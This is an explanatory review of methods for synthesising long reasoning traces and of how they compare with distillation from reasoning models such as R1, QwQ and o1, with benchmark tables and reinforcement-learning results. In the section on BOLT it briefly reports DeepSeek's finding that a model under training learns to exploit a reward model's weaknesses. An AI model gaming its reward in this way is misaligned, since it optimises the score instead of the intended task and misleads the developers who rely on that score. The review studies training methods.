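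The pipeline also has to choose which branches to visit. With three options at each of five steps, a tree has 3⁵ = 243 complete paths, and a trace that followed them all would be useless. One way to choose is with a process reward model, which scores each step instead of just the final answer. The researchers tried several versions, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of attempts to reproduce o1, reports that training such a model on labels from o1-mini worked better than Math-Shepherd, an existing alternative.

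According to the same review, the tree came from beam search, which extends the few most promising partial solutions at each step, and GPT-4 refined selected nodes. *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024) describes the method more generally, with Monte Carlo search as an example, and adds that the fine-tuned model can generate material for another round. The published comparison with shortcut learning used only 327 traces, which produced a gain of about 8 points on MATH-500.

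### Prompting for one step at a time

Another option is to build the trace in order, with a separate prompt for each kind of step. Yeo and colleagues studied the chains of thought that OpenAI had published for o1-preview and sorted their contents into five actions:

- **Clarify** restates the problem and the goal without trying to solve it.
- **Decompose** proposes the next subgoal, along with some alternatives.
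- **Solution step** carries out one calculation towards the current subgoal.
- **Reflection** checks the result and decides whether to continue or try something else.
- **Answer** gives the final answer and ends the trace.

Yeo and colleagues used o1-mini for reflection and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for the other actions, because reflection requires self-correction and was harder to do well. After each action, a program extracts the next action from the model's output, sends the matching prompt and appends the new text to the trace. The models' output therefore determines when the reasoning branches or loops back.

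The decomposition prompt instructs the model to phrase each subgoal as a tentative idea and not to repeat earlier ones, since repetition could cause an endless loop. The reflection prompt calls for a quick check that does not simply redo the calculation. The model can solve the problem by an easier method, substitute particular values, or work backwards from the answer. It must also state whether the current subgoal and the larger goal have been met, and suggest a new subgoal if not.

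On the digit problem, the pipeline might produce the following trace:

| Action | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Qwen | I need to count the two-digit numbers whose digits add up to 9. |
| Decompose | Qwen | Maybe I could list the pairs of digits. |
| Solution step | Qwen | 1 + 8, 2 + 7, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 all work in either order, so 4 × 2 = 8. |
| Reflection | o1-mini | 90 also works, since 9 + 0 = 9, but it is not in my list. Alternatively, I could include pairs with 0. |
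| Solution step | Qwen | 0 and 9 give only 90, so 8 + 1 = 9. |
| Reflection | o1-mini | The multiples of 9 from 18 to 90 are 9 × 2 up to 9 × 10, which is nine numbers. This matches. |
| Answer | Qwen | 9 |

The reflections here are based on the text so far, without a label showing where the mistake is, which makes the method closer to real reasoning than T1's. But a trace contains a correction only if Qwen happens to make a mistake and o1-mini catches it. On an easy problem, every check will probably confirm what came before.

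The prompts also require the alternative subgoals in decomposition and the new subgoal in reflection to begin with "Alternatively". Elsewhere in their work, Yeo and colleagues count this word to estimate how often a trained model branches. On traces from their own pipeline, this count would mostly measure how often the program had used those two prompts.

Applying the method to the 7,500 training problems in MATH and keeping traces with correct answers produced about 200,000 traces, or roughly 27 per problem. The reflections and the list of actions both came from a reasoning model, so the set doesn't test what ordinary models can write unaided.

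### Giving a model examples to follow

An ordinary model may also produce long reasoning if it sees what such reasoning looks like. Chae and colleagues used their 1,000 outlines of o1's reasoning in this way. For each new question, the pipeline finds the most relevant outlines and puts them in GPT-4o's prompt as examples. It ranks them by

$$\text{score} = d \times \frac{\min(b_1, b_2)}{\max(b_1, b_2)}$$

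where *d* measures how closely the subjects match and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two token budgets under comparison. A shared main category adds 1 to *d*, and each shared subcategory adds 0.2. An outline with the same category, two shared subcategories and a budget of 3,000 tokens against 4,000 would score 1.4 × 0.75 = 1.05. It would rank just above one that matched the budget exactly but shared only the main category.

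GPT-4o then writes the trace in stages. It estimates how many steps the new question needs and writes a heading for each one. For the digit problem, the headings might be "Understanding the question", "Listing digit pairs", "Looking for missing cases" and "Verifying the total". It expands the headings one at a time, with the reasoning so far, the current heading and the next heading in its prompt. After expanding the last heading, it writes the solution.

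The outline gives a long text a coherent structure, which GPT-4o has difficulty maintaining on its own. But it also sets each check before there is any working to check, so GPT-4o will write a passage under "Looking for missing cases" whether or not the list of pairs is complete. The procedure has no step that introduces mistakes, so a correction again depends on GPT-4o making an error in one passage and detecting it in a later one.

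GPT-4o also compared the final answers with reference answers, and 76% passed. The questions come from Magpie, a synthetic dataset of reasoning, mathematics and coding problems, so some of the reference answers may be wrong. The finished traces have up to 30 steps and 20,000 tokens.

The pipeline sets the number of headings, so the developer can also use it to control trace length. Chae and colleagues built two more versions of the collection with 50% and 25% of the original budget. The traces became shorter, but at 25% GPT-4o had to fit too much into each step and the reasoning became confusing.

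The examples changed the structure of GPT-4o's reasoning more than its style, as these shares of traces containing each expression show:

| Expression | GPT-4o with a plain prompt | Long CoT Collection | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| "Okay" | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Words beginning "verif-" | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| A question mark | 0% | 27% | 87% |

A trace that rarely uses "Wait" can still contain reflection, since a model can correct itself in other words. Chae and colleagues also had o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model, compare 100 of their traces with R1's. It rated theirs higher for flow of reasoning but slightly lower for strategy and correctness of steps.

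*BOLT* (Pang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) started with far fewer examples, none of them from a reasoning model. The researchers created ten examples of long reasoning themselves and put them in a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which followed their pattern without any training and wrote long traces for new questions. They then fine-tuned models of 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters on these traces.

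In a third stage, they continued training on the models' own responses. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that a reward model, trained to judge the quality of a response, favoured good final answers. A reward model does not need a known correct answer, so it suits tasks that have none, such as general conversation. Pang and colleagues tested their models on both conversation and mathematics. However, DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found that, in large training runs, the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

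BOLT is the clearest case of synthesis among these methods. It also suggests that Chae and colleagues may not have needed 1,000 outlines just to stop an ordinary model from reasoning linearly. But their larger collection also lets the pipeline match the subject and length of each new question.

### Working backwards from a finished text

Most of these pipelines use a known answer to sort attempts or reject bad traces. A short story has no correct answer, and even a good reward model scores stories unreliably. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by starting with a good piece of writing and searching for a chain of thought that could have led to it. Training on these traces teaches a model to plan before it writes, without distillation or reinforcement learning.

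Given a request *x* and a good text *y*, the aim is to find reasoning *z* that makes *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) high. A high probability is not enough by itself, because a plan that quoted the finished text would make *y* almost certain but teach a model nothing about planning. Useful reasoning also has to explain the choices in the text without revealing the text itself.

DeepWriter, a model trained with this method, reflects as intended. Given a request for a story about a hero who treats a fantasy world as a video game, it reasons about what the user wants and about the main character, and rejects some of its early ideas, before writing the story. It uses phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", much as R1 does on a mathematics problem. In the training traces, only the finished text is known to be good. The rejected ideas are reconstructions that the original writer may never have had, whereas T1's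 wrong attempts are ones that models actually made.

It is also unclear how much long reasoning can improve writing. *R2-Write* (2026) compared reasoning models, including R1 and the Qwen3 series, with counterparts that answer directly. Reasoning raised scores on two writing benchmarks, but by much less than on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. R1 and similar models learned to reason largely on problems with checkable answers, so traces designed for writing might improve it more, though the comparison does not test this.

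### Where R1's first traces came from

Several of these pipelines borrowed outlines, a list of actions or the reflections themselves from o1. DeepSeek had no open reasoning model of comparable strength to copy when it developed R1, so it drew its cold-start data from a mixture of sources. In its first account, in January 2025, it mentioned prompting models with an example of long reasoning, asking them directly for answers with reflection and verification, and collecting readable outputs from R1-Zero. The first two are forms of synthesis. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, an independent study of the model from April 2025, noted that the exact composition of the data was unknown.

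A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives more detail about how DeepSeek filtered and restyled the R1-Zero traces. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite others. A program checked mathematical answers against the references, and other rules removed repetitive or mixed-language text. DeepSeek-V3 translated any reasoning that was not in the language of the question. R1-Zero gave only an answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek also instructed V3 to write a short solution for the user without adding new steps.

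DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites. These needed an extra stage because the official tests were not public. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs to generate test inputs. DeepSeek then ran known correct solutions to find and remove invalid tests, and from the rest chose tests that exposed errors in known wrong solutions.

Given a few examples, V3 also generated short traces for sums such as 1 + 1, so that the model would learn to answer easy questions briefly. Reasoning models often have trouble doing this. Chae and colleagues report that QwQ-32B used around 1,500 tokens to work out 1 + 1 + 3.

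Synthesis therefore filled some of the gaps left by R1-Zero's traces, and DeepSeek used it again for its later set of 800,000 examples. For some general tasks, such as writing and factual question answering, DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer, and annotators checked the results. DeepSeek found that these artificial traces helped the model interpret requests more precisely. It also trained the six distilled models, the best-known students of R1, on the same 800,000 examples, so they too learned partly from synthesised reasoning.

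## Accuracy and response length after fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues report the widest gap between the two kinds of data, after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on each. The synthesised set had about 5,000 traces on hard problems from T1's public data, and the distilled set had about 50,000 of R1's traces from OpenThoughts, filtered for length and accuracy. Before any reinforcement learning, they tested both models on MATH-500, AIME 2024, Omni-MATH (4,428 olympiad-level problems) and LiveAoPS (3,863 problems from an online forum for competition mathematics). Each cell below gives accuracy, with the mean response length in tokens in brackets. The last column divides the distilled figures by the synthesised ones.

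| Test | Before fine-tuning | Synthesised traces | Distilled traces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 47.04% (630) | 19.72% (1,151) | 82.88% (5,078) | 4.2 (4.4) |
| AIME 2024 | 3.33% (2,202) | 6.67% (2,254) | 33.33% (15,507) | 5.0 (6.9) |
| Omni-MATH | 19.00% (1,430) | 5.80% (1,917) | 38.40% (9,380) | 6.6 (4.9) |
| LiveAoPS | 17.34% (1,601) | 10.21% (2,764) | 49.52% (9,057) | 4.9 (3.3) |

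Despite its long responses, the distilled student uses fewer tokens per correct answer than the student trained on synthesised data on two benchmarks. Dividing response length by accuracy gives 24,400 tokens with distillation and 33,100 with synthesis on Omni-MATH, and 18,300 and 27,100 on LiveAoPS. On MATH-500 the two students are close, at about 6,100 and 5,800. The original model uses fewer tokens per correct answer than either student, presumably because it mostly solves the easy problems.

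The student did worse on three of the four tests after training on the synthesised traces. On the fourth, AIME, it improved only from one correct answer to two. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results to the simple strategies usually used to synthesise data, which they think cannot capture a strong model's complex reasoning.

That may be right, but the experiment can't show how much the source of the traces matters, because the distilled set was ten times larger and came from a different pool of problems. The difference in size could explain much of the rise to 82.88%. It less easily explains the fall to 19.72%, since a small set of harmless traces should leave a model roughly where it started. It would have been useful to train the same student on 5,000 of R1's traces as well. If its score also fell, the cause would probably be that a small student had too little data to learn a new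 way of working. If it rose, the cause would be T1's traces or the problems they cover.

### Equal numbers of traces

Yeo and colleagues removed both of these differences. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 traces, either their own constructed ones or ones from QwQ-32B-Preview. Both sets covered the same MATH training problems and included only traces with correct answers. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems from university courses. They also used 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

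| Test | Constructed | Distilled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 54.1 | 5.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| TheoremQA | 21.0 | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.1 | 32.0 | 13.9 |

The distilled student still scores higher on every test, but its MATH-500 score is now 1.1 times the other student's, compared with 4.2 times in the first experiment. If each student answered each question once, the standard error of the MATH-500 difference is about 3 points, so the 5.9-point gap is suggestive but not overwhelming. The AIME difference is less than a fifth of one problem. Only the MMLU-Pro gap is far too large to be due to chance. Both students trained only on mathematics, so the skills learned from QwQ's traces seem to have carried over to other subjects much better.

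Even this comparison is not quite equal, because Yeo and colleagues matched only the number of traces, and 200,000 long traces contain more text than 200,000 short ones. When they trained the same student on more of QwQ's traces, its MATH-500 score rose above 70% at 3.5 billion tokens and was still climbing. The extra data from the same teacher added at least 16 points, nearly three times as much as changing the source did when the number of traces was fixed.

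They also trained the student on short solutions from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Accuracy levelled off below 55%, and a sixfold increase in tokens added only about 3 points. Training on the constructed traces gave 48.2%, so Llama may have learned little more from them than it would have from ordinary solutions, despite the reflections from o1-mini.

### Fifty traces against five thousand

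Another way to deal with the problem of dataset size is to give synthesis the larger dataset. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin et al., 2025) did this with 50 competition-style problems and a larger student, Qwen2.5-32B. The distilled dataset had one correct QwQ-32B-Preview trace per problem. The synthesised dataset had thousands of correct solutions to the same problems from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was prompted to think aloud, doubt itself and check its answers. In one version, the prompt also included 20 of QwQ's traces as examples.

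They then had the ordinary model edit these solutions to add more reflection. One editing prompt told it to merge a wrong attempt with a right one, much as T1's pipeline does. Volunteers with mathematics competition experience also wrote reasoning for all 50 problems. The test set had 256 problems from AIME and HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the student answers each problem 64 times and its most common answer is scored.

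| Training traces | Number | Mean length | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3% | 33.6% |
| Ordinary model, instructions only | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Ordinary model, with QwQ examples | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| The same, edited to include a wrong attempt | 4,953 | 1,406 | 11.1% | 15.2% |
| Human volunteers, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5% | 15.2% |

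The largest synthesised sets had about a hundred times as many traces as the distilled set and at least 35 times as much text. Models trained on them still scored 7 to 8 points lower on a single attempt and more than 18 points lower on the majority vote. A lack of data therefore cannot fully explain why synthesis does worse.

The synthesised traces did not harm the student in the way Chen and colleagues saw. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B scored 5.4% with QwQ's 20 examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning on the synthesised sets raised it to about the level of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model more than twice its size, which scored 11.7%. However, Du and colleagues saw no sign that the student had begun to reason the way a reasoning model does.

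The result also depends on the size of the student model. Du and colleagues repeated the distillation runs with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and neither did better than the 72-billion-parameter model. A few dozen traces are evidently too few for a student like the one Chen and colleagues used, so the amount of data probably matters more in Chen's experiment than in Du's.

### Teaching a reasoning model one new habit

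Synthesis comes much closer to distillation in a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which the student could already reason at length. They started with DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model and taught it to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. For distillation, they asked R1 to solve 3,000 problems using code and kept about 800 traces that contained code and reached the correct answer.

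The student itself did not follow the same request well. Chen and colleagues suspect that its earlier training on long traces had weakened its ability to follow instructions. Instead, they cut its ordinary reasoning at random steps and inserted a sentence suggesting that it use code to double-check. The student then continued from there, with the results of the code in view. Fine-tuning on these traces gave the following scores, averaged over eight attempts per problem:

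| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no code) | 70.4 | 51.7 | 33.0 |
| 1,000 self-generated traces | 74.6 | 60.4 | 45.8 |
| 3,000 self-generated traces | 72.1 | 65.0 | 47.5 |
| 800 R1 traces | 81.7 | 64.2 | 45.4 |

The student trained on 3,000 self-generated traces scored 9.6 points lower on AIME 2024 than the one trained on R1's traces, but slightly higher on the other two tests. Over all three tests, the 3,000 traces produced about 80% of the gain from R1's traces, and the 1,000-trace set, which is close to R1's in size, produced about 70%. With 30 problems per test, ranking the two would be unwise. When the students wrote code but could not run it, both still beat the original model on average, so part of the benefit came from writing the code.

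Here a pipeline placed each check, as in most synthesis, but a reasoning model wrote the rest of the text, and the student could already explore and backtrack. The inserted checks did no visible harm, which suggests that the poor results elsewhere come more from the text that ordinary models write than from artificial prompts to check it.

### Rearranging a student's own attempts

Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SkillFactory*, tested whether ordinary models can supply the text as well. They sampled right and wrong attempts from the student, had it judge each one, and joined the attempts and accurate judgements with stock phrases such as "Let me verify my answer". They compared this with R1's traces on the same training set, which used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 2 can make 16 as (3 + 5) × 2.

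The students trained on puzzles with three numbers and took tests with four to six. They also took a range of other tests, including word puzzles, multiplication and primary-school mathematics. Average accuracy before any reinforcement learning was:

| Student and test | Before | Own attempts rearranged | R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder Countdown | 1.9 | 2.8 | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, other tests | 26.9 | 25.9 | 28.6 |
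| Qwen2.5-7B, harder Countdown | 14.4 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | 54.8 | 53.1 | 64.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B, harder Countdown | 23.6 | 37.5 | 37.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, other tests | 47.5 | 56.5 | 56.1 |

The smallest student gained almost nothing from training on its own attempts, perhaps because it rarely solved the puzzles in a way it could learn from. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on its own attempts, nearly matched distillation on Countdown, but only R1's traces helped it on other tasks. Yeo and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a small gap on the trained subject and a large one outside it.

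The two versions of Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, score within about 2 points of each other on all 13 tests, including some where both improved by more than 20 points and one where both fell by about 15. That is oddly close for models trained on such different text, and it would be worth repeating the run before concluding much from it.

Sprague and colleagues did not expect this stage to raise accuracy, because it was meant to prepare the models for reinforcement learning. They also tried a version of BOLT on the 1.5-billion-parameter student, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote the traces after seeing ten examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy on primary-school problems fell from 59.2% to 23.4%. As in the T1 experiment, this shows that synthesised traces from another model can substantially reduce a small student's accuracy.

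### General reasoning

Most of these students trained on mathematics or puzzles. The Long CoT Collection, which GPT-4o wrote with o1's outlines as examples, covers a broader range of questions, and Chae and colleagues tested it on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 22.7% to 36.4% on GPQA and from 43.7% to 44.5% on MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 49.9% to 51.4% on MMLU-Pro. They set its GPQA score beside those of three 7-billion-parameter models distilled from R1:

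| Model | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6 |
| The same, trained on the Long CoT Collection | 39.9 |
| Bespoke-7B (R1 traces) | 38.9 |
| OpenThinker-7B (R1 traces) | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | 49.1 |

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. The lead over Bespoke-7B is two questions and the deficit to OpenThinker-7B is five, so these three models are effectively tied. DeepSeek's model is 18 questions ahead, but it had about 800,000 training examples and started from a different Qwen model. Some of the scores come from other groups, who may have used different prompts and settings.

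The collection clearly helped Llama, which answered about 27 more GPQA questions correctly after fine-tuning. Qwen's gain of four or five questions could be noise. On MATH-500 and AIME 2024, the fine-tuned Qwen beat the original only when given many attempts per problem, such as 16 or 32. Chae and colleagues say that their data brought no dramatic improvement over direct distillation.

### Source, amount and length

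The choice of problems is probably the least important difference between these experiments. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) kept the total number of sampled traces roughly constant and varied the number of problems from 500 with 128 attempts each to 16,000 with four each. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks hardly changed for any of the four students. Du and colleagues also found little difference between 10 problems with five traces each and 50 problems with one. Variety matters more when a student must do well in several subjects, which neither experiment tested.

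Length is harder to separate from source, because exploring and checking take up space. Du and colleagues came closest. From 512 QwQ solutions to each problem, they picked correct ones of different lengths and built four sets of 50:

| Mean length of QwQ traces | One attempt | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,421 | 19.7% | 27.0% |
| 4,008 | 21.8% | 34.0% |
| 6,049 | 23.3% | 34.8% |
| 7,898 | 22.3% | 37.1% |

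More than tripling the length added only 2 to 4 points to single-attempt accuracy but 10 to majority-vote accuracy. Even the shortest set beat the human-written solutions of 2,679 tokens by 14 points, so long text is not enough by itself. However, the human writers differed in style, which Du and colleagues suspect made their solutions harder to learn from.

For synthesised traces, length seems to matter more. When Chae and colleagues cut the token budget of their traces to a half and then to a quarter, MATH-500 accuracy fell from 66.6% to 60.7% and then to 57.6%. The shortest traces were also more confusing, so this drop reflects quality as well as length.

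Yu and colleagues instead collected both long and short traces from one model, Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. The traces averaged 9,062 tokens with long reasoning and 1,337 without. A third set, of short solutions from NuminaMath, averaged 426. With the standard training loss, students generally did better when trained on longer and more complex traces. The same small model was therefore a better teacher when it reasoned at length, so distillation's advantage does not come only from the teacher's greater knowledge. The longer traces also contained more backtracking and self-correction, so this experiment does not separate the effects of those behaviours from the effect of length either.

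They also found that the training loss can change which data looks better. For a token with probability *p*, some researchers minimise −*p* instead of the usual −log *p*. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p)$$

so a token with probability 0.01 has 100 times as much influence under the standard loss as under the alternative. The alternative worked better on the short NuminaMath solutions, where many surprising tokens may be noise, and much worse on the 9,062-token traces, where they often mark a change of direction. A developer who compares short synthesised traces with long distilled ones under a single loss may therefore favour one side without meaning to.

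The loss also affects response length. After training on the longest traces with the standard loss, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 14,000 tokens per response and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 13,000. With the alternative loss, both averaged more than 20,000. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn difficult transitions, including when to stop. Long responses after fine-tuning can therefore mean that a student has learned the teacher's reasoning badly.

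The closest 2026 comparison of the two sources, *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), favours synthesis. Wang took 5,000 coding examples from Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and replaced the reasoning while keeping the questions and answers. A Qwen model trained on traces from a larger Qwen reasoning model wrote the new reasoning to fit each answer. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with the new reasoning scored 68.3% on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, compared with 64.6% when trained with Fable 5's own reasoning. On MBPP+, a similar set, the scores were 59.5% and 52.4%.

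These are single runs, and the student that learned from Fable 5's reasoning was unstable. Its HumanEval+ score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered to 64.6% during training, so its final lead of 3.7 points means little. Its lead on MBPP+ held at all five checkpoints. Wang also advertises a data service built on the method, which is another reason to wait for a replication.

A second pair of runs compared two synthesis methods on the same questions and answers, with the answers taken from OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. Wang's method reached 59.2% and 60.1% on the two tests, while the other method reached 3.7% and 6.6%.

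As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to keep the student, problems, number of traces and length the same while changing only whether a reasoning model or an ordinary one wrote the traces. Li and colleagues controlled the problems and the correctness of answers, but compared two distillation teachers. A fair guess from existing experiments is that source alone accounts for about 5 to 10 points on competition mathematics when an ordinary model writes the reasoning, and sometimes more in other subjects. The 63-point gap on MATH-500 in the T1 experiment is far larger, and most of it probably comes from the amount of data and the particular traces.

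## Gains from reinforcement learning after each kind of data

Developers who fine-tune a student model on long traces usually plan to follow with reinforcement learning, so a low score after fine-tuning may not matter much. Researchers judge the reinforcement learning stage by the points a model gains, its final accuracy, and the number of training steps it needs. A data source can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, though researchers often treat them as one result.

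Ranking models by gain can give the opposite order to ranking them by final accuracy. Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, both directly and after fine-tuning it on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. They also trained two Llama-3.1-8B students of QwQ, one fine-tuned only on MATH problems and the other on an equal mixture of MATH and questions from the web. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of one reinforcement learning recipe on two students of R1, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model and a stronger model they had fine-tuned at Nvidia.

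| Start | Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no fine-tuning | Average of four | 21.2 | 41.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QwQ traces | Average of four | 47.3 | 49.7 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QwQ traces on MATH | Average of four | 27.9 | 30.8 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QwQ traces on MATH and web questions | Average of four | 30.8 | 32.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 55.5 | 69.0 | 13.5 |
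| Nvidia's student of R1 | AIME 2024 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 10.6 |

In each pair, the model that gained more finished lower. The first pair is the least evenly matched, because the run without fine-tuning also had a shorter output limit and a different reward. A weak model has more easy problems left to learn, so its first points are easier to gain. Dividing each gain by the points still available partly corrects for this, and by that measure the last two models are similar, at 30% and 28%. The pattern did not hold on AIME 2025, where the stronger of these two models also gained more, 16.4 points against 14.6. A large gain is therefore weak evidence for a data source unless the models started from similar scores.

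### The same training after each source

Chen and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to their two Qwen2.5-7B students, one fine-tuned on T1's synthesised traces and the other on R1's. Before this training, the students scored 19.72% and 82.88% respectively on MATH-500. The synthesis-trained student's responses were short at first and grew steadily longer as its accuracy improved, but it needed more steps to reach results comparable to the other's. The distilled student improved faster, and its responses, which were long at first, fluctuated in length or became shorter.

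The distilled student clearly needed fewer steps here. The comparison is less informative about final accuracy, because Chen and colleagues published curves of accuracy on the training problems but no benchmark scores for the finished models. Steps are also an imperfect measure of computing power. The distilled student wrote about 4.4 times as many tokens per MATH-500 problem before this stage, so each of its early steps probably took several times as much computing power. A student with shorter responses could need twice as many steps and still take less computing power to train, at least until its responses grow.

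The opposite trends in length plausibly arise because the students' responses differed in length before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 7,634 tokens when it solved an AIME 2024 problem and 19,420 when it failed. Reinforcement learning makes successful responses more likely, so it can shorten a model's reasoning without any explicit reward for brevity. Part of the difference arises because hard problems take longer and go wrong more often, and that part doesn't favour shorter responses when the algorithm compares responses to the same problem. Chen and colleagues suggest that the distilled student was also dropping redundant steps it had copied from its teacher. A student that writes short responses has little to drop and benefits from more room to check its work.

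Yeo and colleagues published final scores. They trained their two matched Llama-3.1-8B students further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and trains a second model to estimate future reward.

| Test | Constructed, before | Constructed, after | Distilled, before | Distilled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 48.2 | 52.4 (+4.2) | 54.1 | 59.4 (+5.3) |
| AIME 2024 | 2.9 | 2.7 (−0.2) | 3.5 | 4.0 (+0.5) |
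| TheoremQA | 21.0 | 21.0 (0.0) | 21.8 | 25.2 (+3.4) |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.1 | 19.2 (+1.1) | 32.0 | 34.6 (+2.6) |

They conclude that reinforcement learning can significantly improve the distilled student but "cannot" do the same for the student trained on constructed traces. The MATH-500 results make this hard to accept, because the second student gained about 80% as much as the distilled one, a difference of five or six questions out of 500. The claim holds up better outside competition mathematics. After reinforcement learning, the distilled student correctly answered about 27 more of TheoremQA's 800 questions, while the other student answered no more than before. Both students improved at the kind of problem they practised on, but only the distilled one improved much in other subjects.

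The settings may also have favoured distillation. Yeo and colleagues developed their reward on models distilled from QwQ, then applied the same set-up to the model trained on constructed traces. Such settings can make a difference of more than one point. Liu and colleagues trained their R1 student at three sampling temperatures, which control how varied a model's responses are. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 62.0% to 64.6% at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6% at 0.85 and 65.3% at 1.0. The gain at 0.85 was more than double the gain at 0.6, with the same data.

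Their rule of thumb is to pick a temperature that keeps entropy near 0.3. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. Models trained on different traces will usually differ in entropy, so a fair comparison would tune the temperature for each model. None of the comparisons between models first trained on synthesised data and those first trained on distilled data reports doing so.

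### Large gains from synthesised starts

The best case for synthesis comes from the T1 models themselves. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on their merged right and wrong attempts, then trained them with reinforcement learning on about 30,000 problems. Their scores on AIME 2024 were:

| Model | Developer's own chat version | After synthesised traces | After reinforcement learning |
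|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 1.7 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.7 | 10.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6 | 24.9 | 50.6 |

After fine-tuning, the 14-billion-parameter model was worse than Alibaba's own chat version on all four tests that Hou and colleagues used, but reinforcement learning then nearly tripled its AIME score. Judging T1's traces only by the fine-tuned model's scores would have missed this gain. The largest model's final score matched QwQ-32B-Preview's 50.0%.

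Hou and colleagues designed the second stage to make the model explore. They sampled 64 responses to each problem, whereas Yeo and colleagues sampled four. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, this raises the chance of at least one correct response from about 19% to 96%. They also used a sampling temperature of 1.2. In a separate test of temperature, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 86.4% on MATH-500 at 1.2 but only 78.2% at 0.9, one point above its score before reinforcement learning. At temperatures of 1.0 or lower, training often collapsed after a few steps. A researcher who had tried only 0.9 might well have concluded that reinforcement learning could not improve a model trained on synthesised traces.

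It is unclear how much the traces themselves contributed, because Hou and colleagues did not repeat the run without them or with distilled traces in their place. Two other groups had trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's version reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, and Chen and colleagues' version rose from 2.1% to 37.1% and was still improving when they stopped. These runs used different problems and amounts of computing power, so they give only a rough baseline, but they suggest that most of T1's 50.6% came from reinforcement learning. All three scores are well below the 72.6% of DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

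Fine-tuning on T1's traces seems to have taught the model to write long reasoning, but the length was of little use until after reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues cut off the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning at various lengths and had the original Qwen2.5-32B write a final answer from the truncated text. Longer reasoning barely helped when it came from the model that had only been fine-tuned. When it came from the fully trained model, it raised AIME accuracy from about 30% to 50%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the number of checks, corrections and changes of approach fell early in reinforcement learning and then rose. Hou and colleagues think the model first discarded redundant steps it had picked up from the traces. If so, models trained on synthesised traces also learn some redundant steps that reinforcement learning can remove.

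The result that supporters of synthesis cite most directly comes from Chae and colleagues. They ran GRPO on 10,000 problems with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, both with and without first fine-tuning it on their Long CoT Collection. GRPO improved the fine-tuned model by 13.3% on MATH-500 and 11.5% on GPQA, compared with 5.4% and 5.6% for the model that was not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning first made the gains two to two and a half times as large.

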